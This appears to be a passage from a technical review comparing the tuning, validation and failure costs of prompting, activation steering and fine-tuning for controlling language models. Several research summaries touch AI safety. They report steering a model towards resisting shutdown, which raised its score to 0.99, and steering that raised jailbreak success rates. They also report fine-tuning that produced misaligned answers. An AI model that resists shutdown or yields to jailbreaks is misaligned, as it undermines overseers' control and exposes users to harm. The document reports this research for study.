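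The higher-rank runs also used a lower learning rate of 0.001. LoRA's average rose from 78.8 at rank 1 to 84.2 at rank 4 on Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 82.9 to 76.4 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the rank and the learning rate changed together, their effects can't be separated. A developer who tries only one combination could lose several points.

The amount of data also matters. CLAS, Hsu and colleagues' method for learning the steering coefficient, can use the same data as LoRA. On Llama-3.1-8B, CLAS led LoRA by 83.6 to 75.5 with ten examples, trailed by 82.7 to 87.2 with 100, and led again by 86.4 to 82.1 with 450. LoRA's learning rate was the same at every data size, so poor tuning may explain part of its drop between 100 and 450 examples. Researchers also choose which examples to train on. In AxBench, fine-tuning used only the 72 of 144 examples that contained the concept.

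### How AxBench tuned each method

AxBench, in which prompting did best, describes its tuning in detail. For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions and used every steering method to generate responses to them at 14 coefficients. They split the instructions in half, picked the coefficient with the highest overall score on one half, and reported its score on the other. Choosing a coefficient for each method therefore took 14 × 5 = 70 responses per concept.

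The choice of steering factor can matter a lot. In one of the paper's examples, the concept is positive sentiment and the instruction is to explain natural selection. At a factor of 0.2, a ReFT-r1 vector failed to bring the concept into the answer. At 1.0, the answer earned ratings of 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. At 1.2, the text was no longer about natural selection.

Prompting and fine-tuning involved no such choice. For each concept, a language model wrote one steering prompt from a template, and Wu and colleagues used that prompt unchanged. Fine-tuned models also produced one set of answers, because they have no coefficient to vary.

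Before the main test, Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings of every method that needs training, using ten concepts that overlap with the 500 in the test. The overlap is too small to matter much, but the number of settings available differed between methods, as did the way Wu and colleagues chose among them. The table gives the size of each grid, assuming that they tried every combination of batch size, learning rate, epochs and, for ReFT-r1, two regularisation settings.

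| Method | Training settings | Criterion for choosing them | Choice made for each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none | none | none, one prompt |
| LoRA and LoReFT | 40 on the 2B model, 30 on the 9B model | steering score | none |
| Full fine-tuning | 36 | steering score | none |
| ReFT-r1 | 192 | concept detection | best of 14 coefficients |
| Supervised steering vector | 48 | concept detection | best of 14 coefficients |
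| Difference-in-means | none | none | best of 14 coefficients |

The coefficient choice favours steering. Scoring on separate instructions prevents a lucky result on the selection half from inflating the reported score, but steering still benefits from having 14 attempts. A fair comparison would also try 14 prompt drafts per concept and choose among them in the same way.

Other choices put steering at a disadvantage. To save compute, Wu and colleagues tuned the trained vectors on how well they detect a concept in text, but the reported score measures how well they induce it. These abilities can differ widely, as with the supervised steering vector, which scored 0.912 out of 1 on detection but 0.026 out of 2 on steering. Wu and colleagues also used a single constant coefficient during this tuning, which they acknowledge may have lowered the steering scores. AxBench fixes the layers too, so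 no steering method could benefit from a layer sweep.

The fine-tuning grids were narrower than one might expect from the number of runs. On the 2B model, LoRA's learning rates ran from 0.0003 to 0.001, a factor of about three, whereas Lee and colleagues covered a factor of 1,000. Forty runs in a narrow range can miss the best setting, so LoRA's score probably underestimates what it could reach.

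These tuning differences do not explain prompting's lead over difference-in-means. Choosing among several prompt drafts, to match the tuning of steering coefficients, would probably raise prompting's score and widen the gap. Difference-in-means has no training settings, so tuning for detection did not affect it. Only the fixed layers could have lowered its score. Its best score at any of the four sites was 0.322, and prompting scored 1.075 there, so a better layer would have to more than triple its score to match prompting.

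Prompting's lead over trained vectors is less secure, because detection tuning did affect them and later trained vectors have outscored prompting at some sites. But the prompting scores on the Gemma models are identical, so the later vectors there beat the same single prompt per concept. Searching over even a few prompt drafts might close a gap as small as Heyman and Vandeputte's 0.045 on the 9B model, and none of these comparisons included such a search.

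Hsu and colleagues' comparison has the same asymmetry and a similar outcome. Prompting used one fixed template per task, while steering had its 20 coefficients. On Qwen2.5-7B, the prompts averaged 86.8 over ten tasks, compared with 64.0 for steering with a fixed coefficient and 86.3 for CLAS. These averages leave out a task that removes the model's refusals.

### Expected best-of-n performance

Researchers can correct for unequal tuning without rerunning everything, provided that they keep the score of every setting they tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best score a method would be expected to reach after n tries, for each n, in place of a single best score. Suppose a researcher tries B settings at random and sorts their validation scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. If someone now draws n scores at random from this list, allowing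 repeats, the chance that all n are among the lowest i is (i/B)ⁿ. The chance that the best of them is exactly the i-th is therefore (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ, and the expected best score is

E(n) = Σᵢ vᵢ [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ]

This estimate is too low on average. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed the bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and derived an unbiased alternative. The problem comes from the repeats. With four recorded settings and n = 4, a draw with repeats misses the best setting (3/4)⁴ = 32% of the time, though a researcher who had tried those four settings would certainly have found it. The correction is to average over all groups of n different settings:

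E(n) = Σᵢ vᵢ C(i−1, n−1) / C(B, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator is the number of groups in which the i-th score is the best, which is zero when i is less than n.

In an invented example, methods A and B each have four settings. Method A scores 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66, so its settings matter little. Method B depends heavily on its settings and scores 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. With n = 2, B has six possible pairs of settings. The best score is 0.80 in three of them, 0.50 in two and 0.30 in one, so the corrected estimate is (3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.50 + 0.30)/6 = 0.617.

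| Settings tried | A, corrected | B, corrected | A, original formula | B, original formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.425 | 0.630 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.569 |
| 3 | 0.655 | 0.725 | 0.649 | 0.645 |
| 4 | 0.660 | 0.800 | 0.652 | 0.692 |

A is better for someone who will try one or two settings, and B is better for someone who will try three or more. A paper that reported only the best scores, 0.66 for A and 0.80 for B, would hide this. A paper that gave B four tries and A one, much as AxBench gave steering 14 and prompting one, would report 0.80 against 0.63. That gap overstates B's advantage at any equal number of tries.

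With the original formula, the swap comes at four settings instead of three, because the bias is larger for the method with more scattered scores. However, in a 2021 follow-up, Dodge and colleagues compared three estimators and found that the unbiased one had the highest variance and that the biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better. The choice of estimator matters less when many more settings are recorded than the largest n of interest.

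Both formulas assume that the tries are independent. This is reasonable for random draws of a learning rate or for separately written prompts. It's less reasonable for steering coefficients, since an experienced researcher would start from a sensible value, and it fails for GEPA, where each new prompt builds on earlier ones. For an optimiser like GEPA, the equivalent is to run it several times and plot the best score so far, averaged across runs, against the number of rollouts used.

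### Equal settings and equal compute

Giving each method the same n doesn't give each the same compute, because a setting involves different work in each method. Let D be the cost of deriving one control, E the cost of generating and judging the validation responses for one setting, and W the cost of writing one prompt. For n settings, the costs are roughly:

- Steering, with one vector and n coefficients: D + nE
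- Prompting, with n drafts: n(W + E)
- Fine-tuning, with n training configurations: n(D + E)

An experimenter can derive a steering vector once and then try many coefficients, but every new learning rate requires a new training run. In AxBench, testing a fine-tuning setting therefore took much more compute than testing a steering coefficient. Even the shortest LoRA run on the 9B model makes 12 passes through 72 examples of about 118 tokens each, so it runs about 100,000 tokens forwards and backwards through the model. Testing one steering coefficient on five instructions generates at most 640 tokens. Training processes each token faster than generation does, because the model handles a whole example at once, but that is unlikely to make up for a 160-fold difference in the number of tokens.

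When there is little training data and answers are long, a method that needs only forward passes may be no faster to tune than one that needs gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, Hsu and colleagues' search over 20 coefficients took 3,910 seconds, or about 196 seconds per coefficient, while training CLAS took 195 seconds. On their other three models, too, testing a single coefficient took longer than the whole training run. Testing a coefficient requires generating new responses, but training CLAS does not.

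Hsu and colleagues do not time LoRA, but it used the same examples, training objective and maximum number of epochs as CLAS. If it took about as long as CLAS, the time spent on the coefficient search would have been enough for about 20 LoRA runs chosen by validation loss, or about ten if each run also generated responses for a judge. LoRA used only one learning rate and still beat fixed-coefficient steering on all four models, so that result would probably hold with an equal budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA scored 82.9 over ten tasks and CLAS scored 83.5, but CLAS might not keep that lead if LoRA had an equal budget.

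Which method wins can depend on whether the tuning budget is counted in settings or in compute. In the invented example, suppose each setting of method B takes twice as much compute as a setting of method A. With four settings each, B leads by 0.80 to 0.66. If both methods get only enough compute for four settings of A, B can try just two, and A leads by 0.66 to 0.62. A comparison should therefore state both the number of settings and the compute they took. Someone who pays by the GPU-hour needs to know the compute, while someone who must read every output by hand may care more about the number of settings.

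### Quality at fixed cost and cost at fixed quality

Comparing methods at an equal budget measures quality at fixed cost. A developer often needs the reverse, cost at fixed quality, because they know how much less sycophantic the model must be and want the method that gets there with the smallest budget. If Q(c) is the expected best score a method reaches with budget c, then its cost at quality q is the smallest c for which Q(c) is at least q. Both answers come from the same curve, but they can be very different numbers.

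In the invented example, A needs one setting to reach a target of 0.60 and B needs two, so A is cheaper if their settings cost the same. With a target of 0.70, B needs three settings. None of A's four settings reaches that target, so A's low cost per setting is irrelevant.

Claims that steering is cheap often don't compare costs at equal performance. If a developer needs an AxBench score of 0.7, the cost of reaching it with a difference-in-means vector is unknown, and the vector may not be able to reach it. The vector is a weaker control, so its cost isn't comparable with that of a prompt or a LoRA that scores 0.7. Dividing score by cost doesn't solve the problem, because a control with almost no effect can still have a high ratio if it is cheap enough.

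A weaker control can still be the right choice if it is strong enough to reach the developer's target. For instance, a developer who can reach the target with one of Kelkar and colleagues' ready-made role vectors has no reason to build a custom one. The developer has to set the target before choosing a control, and the target has to include limits on side effects such as incoherent text.

Prompting doesn't always have the advantage. In the task that Hsu and colleagues designed to remove a model's refusals, fixed-coefficient steering scored 76 on Qwen2.5-7B and the prompt scored 13. The prompt took almost no compute to produce, but it fell short of a target score of 70, so the compute needed to reach that target by prompting is unknown. The compute needed by steering is known, and it includes the search over 20 coefficients.

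## The evaluation runs needed to validate a control

The winning score in a search for the best setting is poor evidence that the control works. Validating the control requires an accurate estimate of how well the chosen setting performs, which takes many more prompts than finding out which candidate is best. These prompts must not have been used to choose the setting.

### Tuning and testing on separate questions

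Kelkar and colleagues separate tuning from testing well. They measured sycophancy with 300 multiple-choice questions and showed each one with its answers in both orders, because Gemma 2 27B is strongly biased toward option A. They split the questions evenly into tuning and test sets, keeping both orderings of a question together. On the tuning questions, they tried eight nonzero coefficients for each vector, repeated the selection with five random seeds, and fixed the coefficient selected most often. They ran the test questions only after this step, using 150 for each of three seeds.

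They also steered with ten random vectors to test whether any vector of the same size would reduce sycophancy. On Gemma, the random vectors had little effect. On Qwen 3 32B, they reduced the model's preference for the agreeing answer by 0.76 on average (a difference in log-probabilities), compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors. Part of those three vectors' effect on Qwen may therefore not depend on their direction. This check adds to the evaluation runs needed for validation, since ten of the 24 conditions on each model were random vectors.

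Of each seed's 150 test questions, 18 to 22 also appeared in another seed's tuning set. This probably had little effect on the results, because the overlap was small and each vector had only eight candidates, but Kelkar and colleagues did not measure the effect.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose each response either shows the intended behaviour or doesn't. If a setting's true success rate is p, its measured rate on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the measurement typically falls from the true rate. For a setting that succeeds half the time, the standard error with 32 prompts is √(0.25/32) = 0.088, so its measured rate will often be as low as 0.41 or as high as 0.59.

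A sweep picks the highest of many such scores. The highest of 110 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.54 standard deviations above the mean. If all 110 settings in Hundia and colleagues' full sweep were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would be about 2.54 × 0.088 = 0.22 too high. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, again with a true success rate of 50%.

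| Settings tried | 32 prompts | 50 prompts | 112 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 110 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Real sweeps overstate the winner's score by less than this. All the settings answer the same prompts, so an easy batch raises every score and doesn't affect which setting wins. Neighbouring coefficients at one layer also produce similar responses, so they tend to succeed or fail on the same prompts. If the errors of any two settings correlate at ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 0.22 to 0.16. Differences in quality between settings reduce it further, because a setting that ruins the text has almost no chance of winning by luck.

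The bias is still large enough to matter in practice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures it in loops that repeatedly propose candidates and keep those that score well. After 19 generations, the gain on the selection set exceeded the gain on 300 held-out items by 1.8 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the size of the selection set. The paper also tests a statistical correction that shrinks each candidate's measured advantage and needs no extra evaluations. The correction removed most of the average bias, but with 16 selection items the error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Because a developer needs an accurate estimate for one particular control, the correction can't replace a held-out test.

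Prompt selection has the same problem, even though it involves no training. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends separate development and evaluation sets for prompts because picking the best of several prompts on labelled data biases the chosen prompt's score on that data.

The held-out test is small compared with a sweep, since only the chosen control and the unmodified model have to run on it. It removes the bias from the reported score but doesn't show whether another setting would have been better. If two settings have true success rates of 0.85 and 0.75 and their errors are independent, a developer using 32 tuning prompts would pick the worse one about 16% of the time. The held-out test would then correctly give a rate of about 0.75, with no sign that a better setting existed. With 200 tuning prompts, the developer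 would pick the worse setting less than 1% of the time. Running all 110 settings on 200 prompts would take 22,000 responses, but a developer can screen them on 32 prompts and rerun only the best five on 200, which adds 1,000 responses to the screening.

Herbster and colleagues chose their settings using the same sweep scores that they report, so their headline results include some of this bias. Llama-3.3-70B reached an honesty score of 75 with fixed-coefficient steering, with a reported uncertainty of 2.9 points. If that is a standard error, the score of the best of 400 equally good and independent settings would be overstated by about 9 points, far less than the 51-point rise from the unsteered score. They also tested the vector on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The honesty rate rose from 53.6% to 77.1%, and this result is free of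 the bias because they had picked the setting on other prompts.

### How many prompts a test needs

A developer may want to know whether a control succeeds 85% of the time or only 80%. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed in each arm (each version being compared) is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% and 85%, n is 7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 prompts per arm and 1,800 responses in total. Larger differences need far fewer prompts, and telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 per arm. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this calculation.

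Steering researchers often use far fewer test prompts. Hundia and colleagues used 32 for open-ended text and 50 for multiple choice, which they say matches prior work. At rates near 50%, 32 prompts per arm can reliably detect only differences of about 35 percentage points or more, and 50 prompts only differences of about 28 or more. These tests can show that a control has a large effect but can't rank two good controls. For example, the apparent fall in sycophancy from 0.86 to 0.82 at the layers with the highest d′ on Llama-3.1-8B is a difference of two questions out of 50. Hundia and colleagues acknowledge the imprecision. Their use of medians reduces much of the noise, but a developer with one model and one behaviour can't do this.

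The easiest improvement is to pair the comparison by giving both versions the same prompts and analysing the difference on each one. This removes the variation that comes from some prompts being hard for both versions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. An unpaired difference has about twice that variance, so pairing halves the number of prompts needed. Telling 80% from 85% then takes about 450 prompts and 900 responses. The reduction may be larger for a control with a mild effect, because a model and a lightly steered copy of it answer most prompts alike.

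Those 900 responses are still almost twice the 480 in Hundia and colleagues' three-layer shortcut search. A developer who uses the shortcut and then validates properly may therefore generate more text to check the control than to find it.

Another option is to average several answers to each question, which reduces the noise from random generation. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paired test on 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. But ten answers take ten times as much generation. Under Miller's assumptions, using the same 1,980 answers per model on 1,980 different questions would lower the detectable difference to about 4.2 points. Repeated sampling is therefore mainly useful when good questions are scarce, as with handwritten scenarios.

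In a multiple-choice test, an experimenter can avoid generation noise by reading the probabilities of the answers, as Miller recommends. This helped Kelkar and colleagues detect fairly small effects. With only one yes-or-no answer to each of 150 questions, even a paired test would have reliably detected only a change of about 11 points, which is more than the 8.9 points by which their purpose-built vector reduced Gemma's sycophancy rate. But probabilities can shift without changing many answers. On Qwen, the Judge vector shifted the preference almost as much as the purpose-built vector did (1.70 against 1.97), but it cut the sycophancy rate by only 4.4 points, compared with 20.9 for the purpose-built vector.

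All of these numbers hold only if the prompts are independent and the scores are accurate. Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark, where many questions share a passage. Similarly, 20 conversations of five turns each are closer to 20 independent observations than to 100.

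Judge errors also increase the number of prompts needed. If a judge misgrades one response in ten at random, true rates of 80% and 85% appear as 74% and 78%, and the unpaired test needs about 1,790 prompts per arm instead of 900. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. The calculations above are therefore best read as minimums.

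### What a full validation covers

A control can pass a test of its target behaviour and still be unfit for use. A full validation covers five areas, and Herbster and colleagues tested four of them.

| Area | Tests |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | 112 honesty scenarios or 40 compassion prompts, plus MASK for honesty |
| Fluency | A separate coherence score from the LLM judge |
| General capability | MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects), MT-Bench (80 multi-turn questions) and AlpacaEval (comparisons with the unsteered model's answers) |
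| Long conversations | 20 five-turn conversations for honesty and 40 ten-turn ones for compassion |
| Unrelated safety behaviour | Jailbreak and false-refusal tests, which are not in their battery |

The capability tests showed damage that the fluency score largely missed. Fixed-coefficient steering towards honesty lowered Llama's coherence only from 94 to 89, but its MMLU accuracy fell by about 13 points from 82.2%. When steering towards compassion at higher coefficients, accuracy fell below 25%, the expected score for random guessing among four options.

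Two of the variants steer only some tokens. With honesty steering, the one that moves their activations to a fixed target scored 65.8% on MMLU, while the one that mirrors them across the classifier's boundary scored 78.9%. Herbster and colleagues explain that the activations for ordinary exam questions fell on the dishonest side of the boundary or close to it, so the first variant steered text that didn't need correcting.

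Capability tests also help interpret results for the target behaviour. Herbster and colleagues had language models play Among Us, a game in which two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the fixed-target variant and to 80% with the mirror variant. They attribute the gains to honesty because, they say, neither variant measurably reduced capability. But the fixed-target variant lost 16 points on MMLU with the same vector, so its impostors may also have played worse. The mirror variant lost only about three points, so its smaller effect is better evidence that honesty raised the win rate.

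Other problems appeared only in longer conversations, so testing single responses would not have revealed them. With fixed-coefficient steering towards compassion, coherence declined over ten turns, and the share of four-word sequences repeated within a response rose from about 4% to 18%.

Steering can also change an unrelated safety behaviour. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, none of which is about refusing harmful requests. They then tested the models with several kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse). The attacks' mean success rate rose from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. In the worst case on the Llama model, it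 rose from 4.7% to 51.2%. Since averages can hide such cases, a developer has to test several kinds of attack.

Li and Kasneci also used 350 harmless requests to measure false refusals, because a model that refuses everything would pass the jailbreak test. They could repair most of the damage by removing one learned direction from each vector, but this requires more training and another round of validation.

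Small side-effect tests can miss a lot of harm. Kelkar and colleagues tested Qwen on 16 true and false factual claims, and it gave the correct fact in all 16 cases with the Skeptic and Judge vectors. This is reassuring, but a model that errs on 17% of such claims would have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

### When judging takes more compute than generating

MMLU needs no judge, but most of the other tests do. Herbster and colleagues ran their judge, gpt-oss-120b, at high reasoning effort, so it writes out its reasoning before each score. They limited each verdict to 2,048 tokens for compassion, 4,096 for single honesty responses and 8,192 for honesty conversations. These are limits, not average lengths, and a verdict can't reach the largest one because the judge's context, which must also hold the text it reads, is limited to 8,192 tokens.

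The compute for each generated token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses for that token. Let the tested model use A parameters and write L tokens, and let the judge use J parameters and write V tokens for each of k verdicts. Ignoring the text that each model reads, judging takes more compute than generating when

k × J × V > A × L

Although gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, it uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. With two verdicts per response, judging matches generating at these verdict lengths:

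| Tested model | Length of response | Break-even length of each verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | 7,168 tokens |
| 70 billion parameters | 360 tokens | 2,520 tokens |
| 9 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | 922 tokens |
| 9 billion parameters | 360 tokens | 324 tokens |

For Llama-3.3-70B, judging a full-length honesty response takes at most 57% of the compute needed to generate it. For a 9-billion-parameter model with the same limits, judging could take up to 4.4 times as much compute as generation. A developer with a small model can therefore expect the judge to account for much of the compute in both the sweep and the final test. The ratio may be different in GPU-hours, since Herbster and colleagues split the judge across four GPUs.

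A scorer that uses less compute can give wrong results. Kelkar and colleagues first graded the factual answers by keyword search, which counted only 9 of the purpose-built vector's 16 answers as correct. An AI reviewer later found the correct fact in all 16. Validation therefore also includes checking a judge against human grades, which takes working time as well as compute.

### Whether the three methods need equal validation

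Sampling error doesn't depend on the method, so testing the target behaviour requires as many test prompts for a system prompt as for a steering vector or a LoRA. It is less clear whether a system prompt also needs the full set of side-effect tests.

There is a good argument that prompting needs fewer evaluation runs than steering or fine-tuning. A prompt leaves the weights and the computation unchanged, so it can only make the model do things that some text could already make it do. Steering can push activations to values that no text would produce, and fine-tuning changes the weights for every input. Results from Herbster and colleagues partly support this argument. A dishonest system prompt lowered Llama's honesty from 93 to 24 but its coherence only from 95 to 94. Steering recovered most of the honesty but lowered coherence by another five points. However, a dismissive prompt lowered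 coherence from 94 to 88, so prompts can also have side effects.

Fine-tuning can do much broader damage. When Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, the share of misaligned answers to other questions rose from 0 to 40.7%, and honesty on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They chose this data to cause harm, so the result is weak evidence of how often fine-tuning on polite disagreements would do the same. But they also cite earlier work in which harmless training data weakened a model's safety behaviour, so a developer can't assume a fine-tuned model is safe just because its training examples look safe.

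Prompts are also vulnerable, because other text can counteract them. The honest and dishonest prompts used by Herbster and colleagues differed only in a closing instruction, which moved the honesty score by 69 points. A model can therefore depend strongly on one instruction, but this isn't direct evidence that users can counteract a prompt, because the instruction was in the system prompt. The jailbreak results are closer to that case, since text alone got unsafe responses from the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B 24.5% of the time, despite its safety training. If text can override behaviour trained into the weights, it can probably also override a one-line request to disagree with mistaken users.

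A prompt's influence may also fade during a conversation. Herbster and colleagues found that steering kept honesty and compassion more stable over several turns than a system prompt alone did.

A developer can therefore reasonably test a prompt more against users who argue with it and in long conversations, and test a steering vector or a LoRA more for general capability and refusals. All three need jailbreak tests, since even an unmodified model can fail them.

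Researchers publishing a comparison have less freedom to choose which evaluations to run on each method. If they run MMLU only on the fine-tuned model, they add evaluation compute to fine-tuning's total that the other methods avoid, and readers can't tell whether the prompt or the vector would have passed. Running the same battery on every method avoids both problems. This takes little extra work, because the unmodified model's scores serve as the baseline for all three methods and each method needs the full battery only at its chosen setting, unless that setting fails.

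## Failed attempts and engineering time

Some attempts to control a model's behaviour fail. A vector may never change the behaviour, a model may ignore a prompt, and a training run may damage the model. A developer pays for these attempts as well as the one that works, and for the hours people spend on all of them. Published comparisons rarely include the cost of failed attempts or of people's time.

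### The cost of a working control

If every attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a developer makes 1/p attempts on average before one works:

expected cost per working control = c / p

Suppose a steering attempt costs $40 and works one time in four, while a LoRA attempt costs $100 and works four times in five. A working control then costs an average of $160 with steering and $125 with LoRA, even though each steering attempt is cheaper. An attempt works if it passes the developer's validation, so a stricter test lowers the success rate and raises the cost of a working control.

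A failed attempt can cost less than a successful one if the developer abandons it early. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success costs s, and a failure costs f. On average there are (1 − p)/p failures before the first success, so the expected cost is s + f(1 − p)/p. If a successful steering attempt costs $40, one attempt in four succeeds, and the developer abandons each failure after spending $15, the expected cost is $40 + 3 × $15 = $85, which makes steering the cheaper method again.

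Both formulas assume that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt, which can be far from true. If half of all behaviours can always be steered and the other half never can, p is 50% across behaviours, but retrying a behaviour from the second half will never help. c/p is still the right average cost per working control for someone who tries many behaviours once each and keeps the controls that work.

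A developer who needs one particular behaviour should plan a fallback in case steering fails. Suppose a steering attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the fallback costs b and always works. Trying steering once and then using the fallback if needed costs c + (1 − p)b on average, which is less than b only if c is less than p × b. With a $40 steering attempt and a $100 fallback, trying steering first is cheaper on average only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time.

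### How often steering fails

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that how often steering succeeds depends on the behaviour. They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets on two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and measured how the preference for the target answer changed as the coefficient rose from −1.5 to 1.5. Many behaviours could not be steered, judged by the median question. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the target answer on almost half of the questions.

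The same datasets tended to be steerable on both models, so switching models may not fix a failed vector. Some of the variation came from the answer format. In one dataset a vector worked better when the target answer was labelled A, and in another when it was labelled B. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the training data, so balancing them won't fix this.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. They built vectors for 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. Every type moved the average preference in the intended direction, but the preference moved the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from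 3% to 50% between datasets.

Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they tended to do well and badly on the same datasets. With 200 or more examples, using fresh ones of the same type made almost no difference, because the resulting vectors were nearly identical. Rewriting the prompts or collecting new examples is therefore more like repeating a failed attempt than making an independent one. Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reaches the same conclusion and attributes the failures to behaviours that no single direction in activation space represents well.

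A question counts as moving the wrong way if the preference falls at all, even when the model still picks the same answer, so these shares are not failure rates for whole attempts. Braun and colleagues used one fixed layer and, in most experiments, a coefficient of 1, so steering might fail less often if the layer and coefficient were tuned.

Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a way to judge whether another steering attempt is worthwhile. It sorts the prompts on which steering failed into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. Billa takes this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt, so more searching is unlikely to help. In 10–27% of failures, the model was very sensitive to small changes in its activations.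 This sensitivity varies between layers, so steering at a different layer might work. The types overlap considerably, so the percentages are rough.

### A retry that worked

Taking activations from different tokens can make a failed steering vector work. Hundia and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-9B towards survival instinct, the tendency to resist being shut down. They scored responses from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. A vector computed from activations averaged over the response raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.45 at the best of 22 layers, so the steered model still leaned slightly towards accepting shutdown. A vector computed from activations at the last token of the prompt raised it from 0.41 to 0.99.

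A developer who stopped after the first vector would have generated 3,520 validation responses and wrongly concluded that steering can't induce this behaviour. The result seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues' finding. They also tried reading activations before the answer and found that no type of prompt was clearly better, but they used one-letter answers, so they had no long response to average over.

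The scores that Hundia and colleagues report for open-ended text can also be used to estimate the cost of a working control. Suppose a vector passes if it scores at least 0.80. The table counts passes across their 15 combinations of behaviour and model. Each attempt includes the validation responses and, for the two kinds of vector that need them, the 256 training responses.

| Source of activations | Layers searched | Passes out of 15 | Responses per attempt | Responses per pass |
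|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 22 | 13 | 3,776 | 4,357 |
| Average over the response | top 3 by d′ | 12 | 736 | 920 |
| Average over the response | top 1 by d′ | 11 | 416 | 567 |
| Last token of the prompt | 22 | 15 | 3,520 | 3,520 |
| Last token of the prompt | top 3 by d′ | 13 | 480 | 554 |
| Last token of the prompt | top 1 by d′ | 9 | 160 | 267 |
| Last token of the response | 22 | 5 | 3,776 | 11,328 |
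| Last token of the response | top 3 by d′ | 3 | 736 | 3,680 |
| Last token of the response | top 1 by d′ | 3 | 416 | 2,080 |

A full sweep takes the same number of responses per attempt whether the vector comes from the last token of the response or from an average over the response. But last-token vectors pass less often, so they take 2.6 times as many responses per successful attempt. Searching one layer fails more often than searching 22, but it takes the fewest responses per successful attempt because each attempt needs so few.

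For a developer who needs one behaviour, it makes sense to start small and extend the search only after a failure. With vectors from the last token of the prompt, all 15 combinations start with 160 responses. Six fail and need another 320 responses to cover the top three layers. Two still fail and need 3,040 more to complete the sweep. The average is 160 + (6/15 × 320) + (2/15 × 3,040), or about 693 responses per combination, and all 15 eventually pass. Running the full sweep every time would take 3,520 responses per combination.

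These figures are rough. A different pass mark would change the success rates, and because each score comes from 32 test prompts, a vector scoring near 0.80 could easily fall on the other side of the mark. Some combinations also started close to the mark. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored about 0.76 for corrigibility without steering.

### Failures that cost as much as successes

Early stopping saves little when most of the work comes before the first test. Subbiah and colleagues generated 5,000 responses for each vector and only about 100 more during the search, so a style that failed took about as much generation as one that worked. If a third of the styles failed, the total would be about 7,650 responses per working vector. A small pilot set could reveal some of these failures sooner.

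Some failures were specific to one model. Emoji use was easy to steer on Qwen2.5-7B but not on Llama-3.1-8B, and onomatopoeia showed the opposite pattern. Six styles, including rhyme and screenplay format, were among the ten least effective on both models. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works poorly for unconventional devices that affect only parts of a text, such as the end of a line.

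Researchers also discard individual settings during a search. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards or away from eight personality tendencies and measured the effect with a questionnaire. They dropped every setting at which the model completed less than 80% of its tasks. Testing the dropped settings still used compute, so a total based only on the reported results would be too low.

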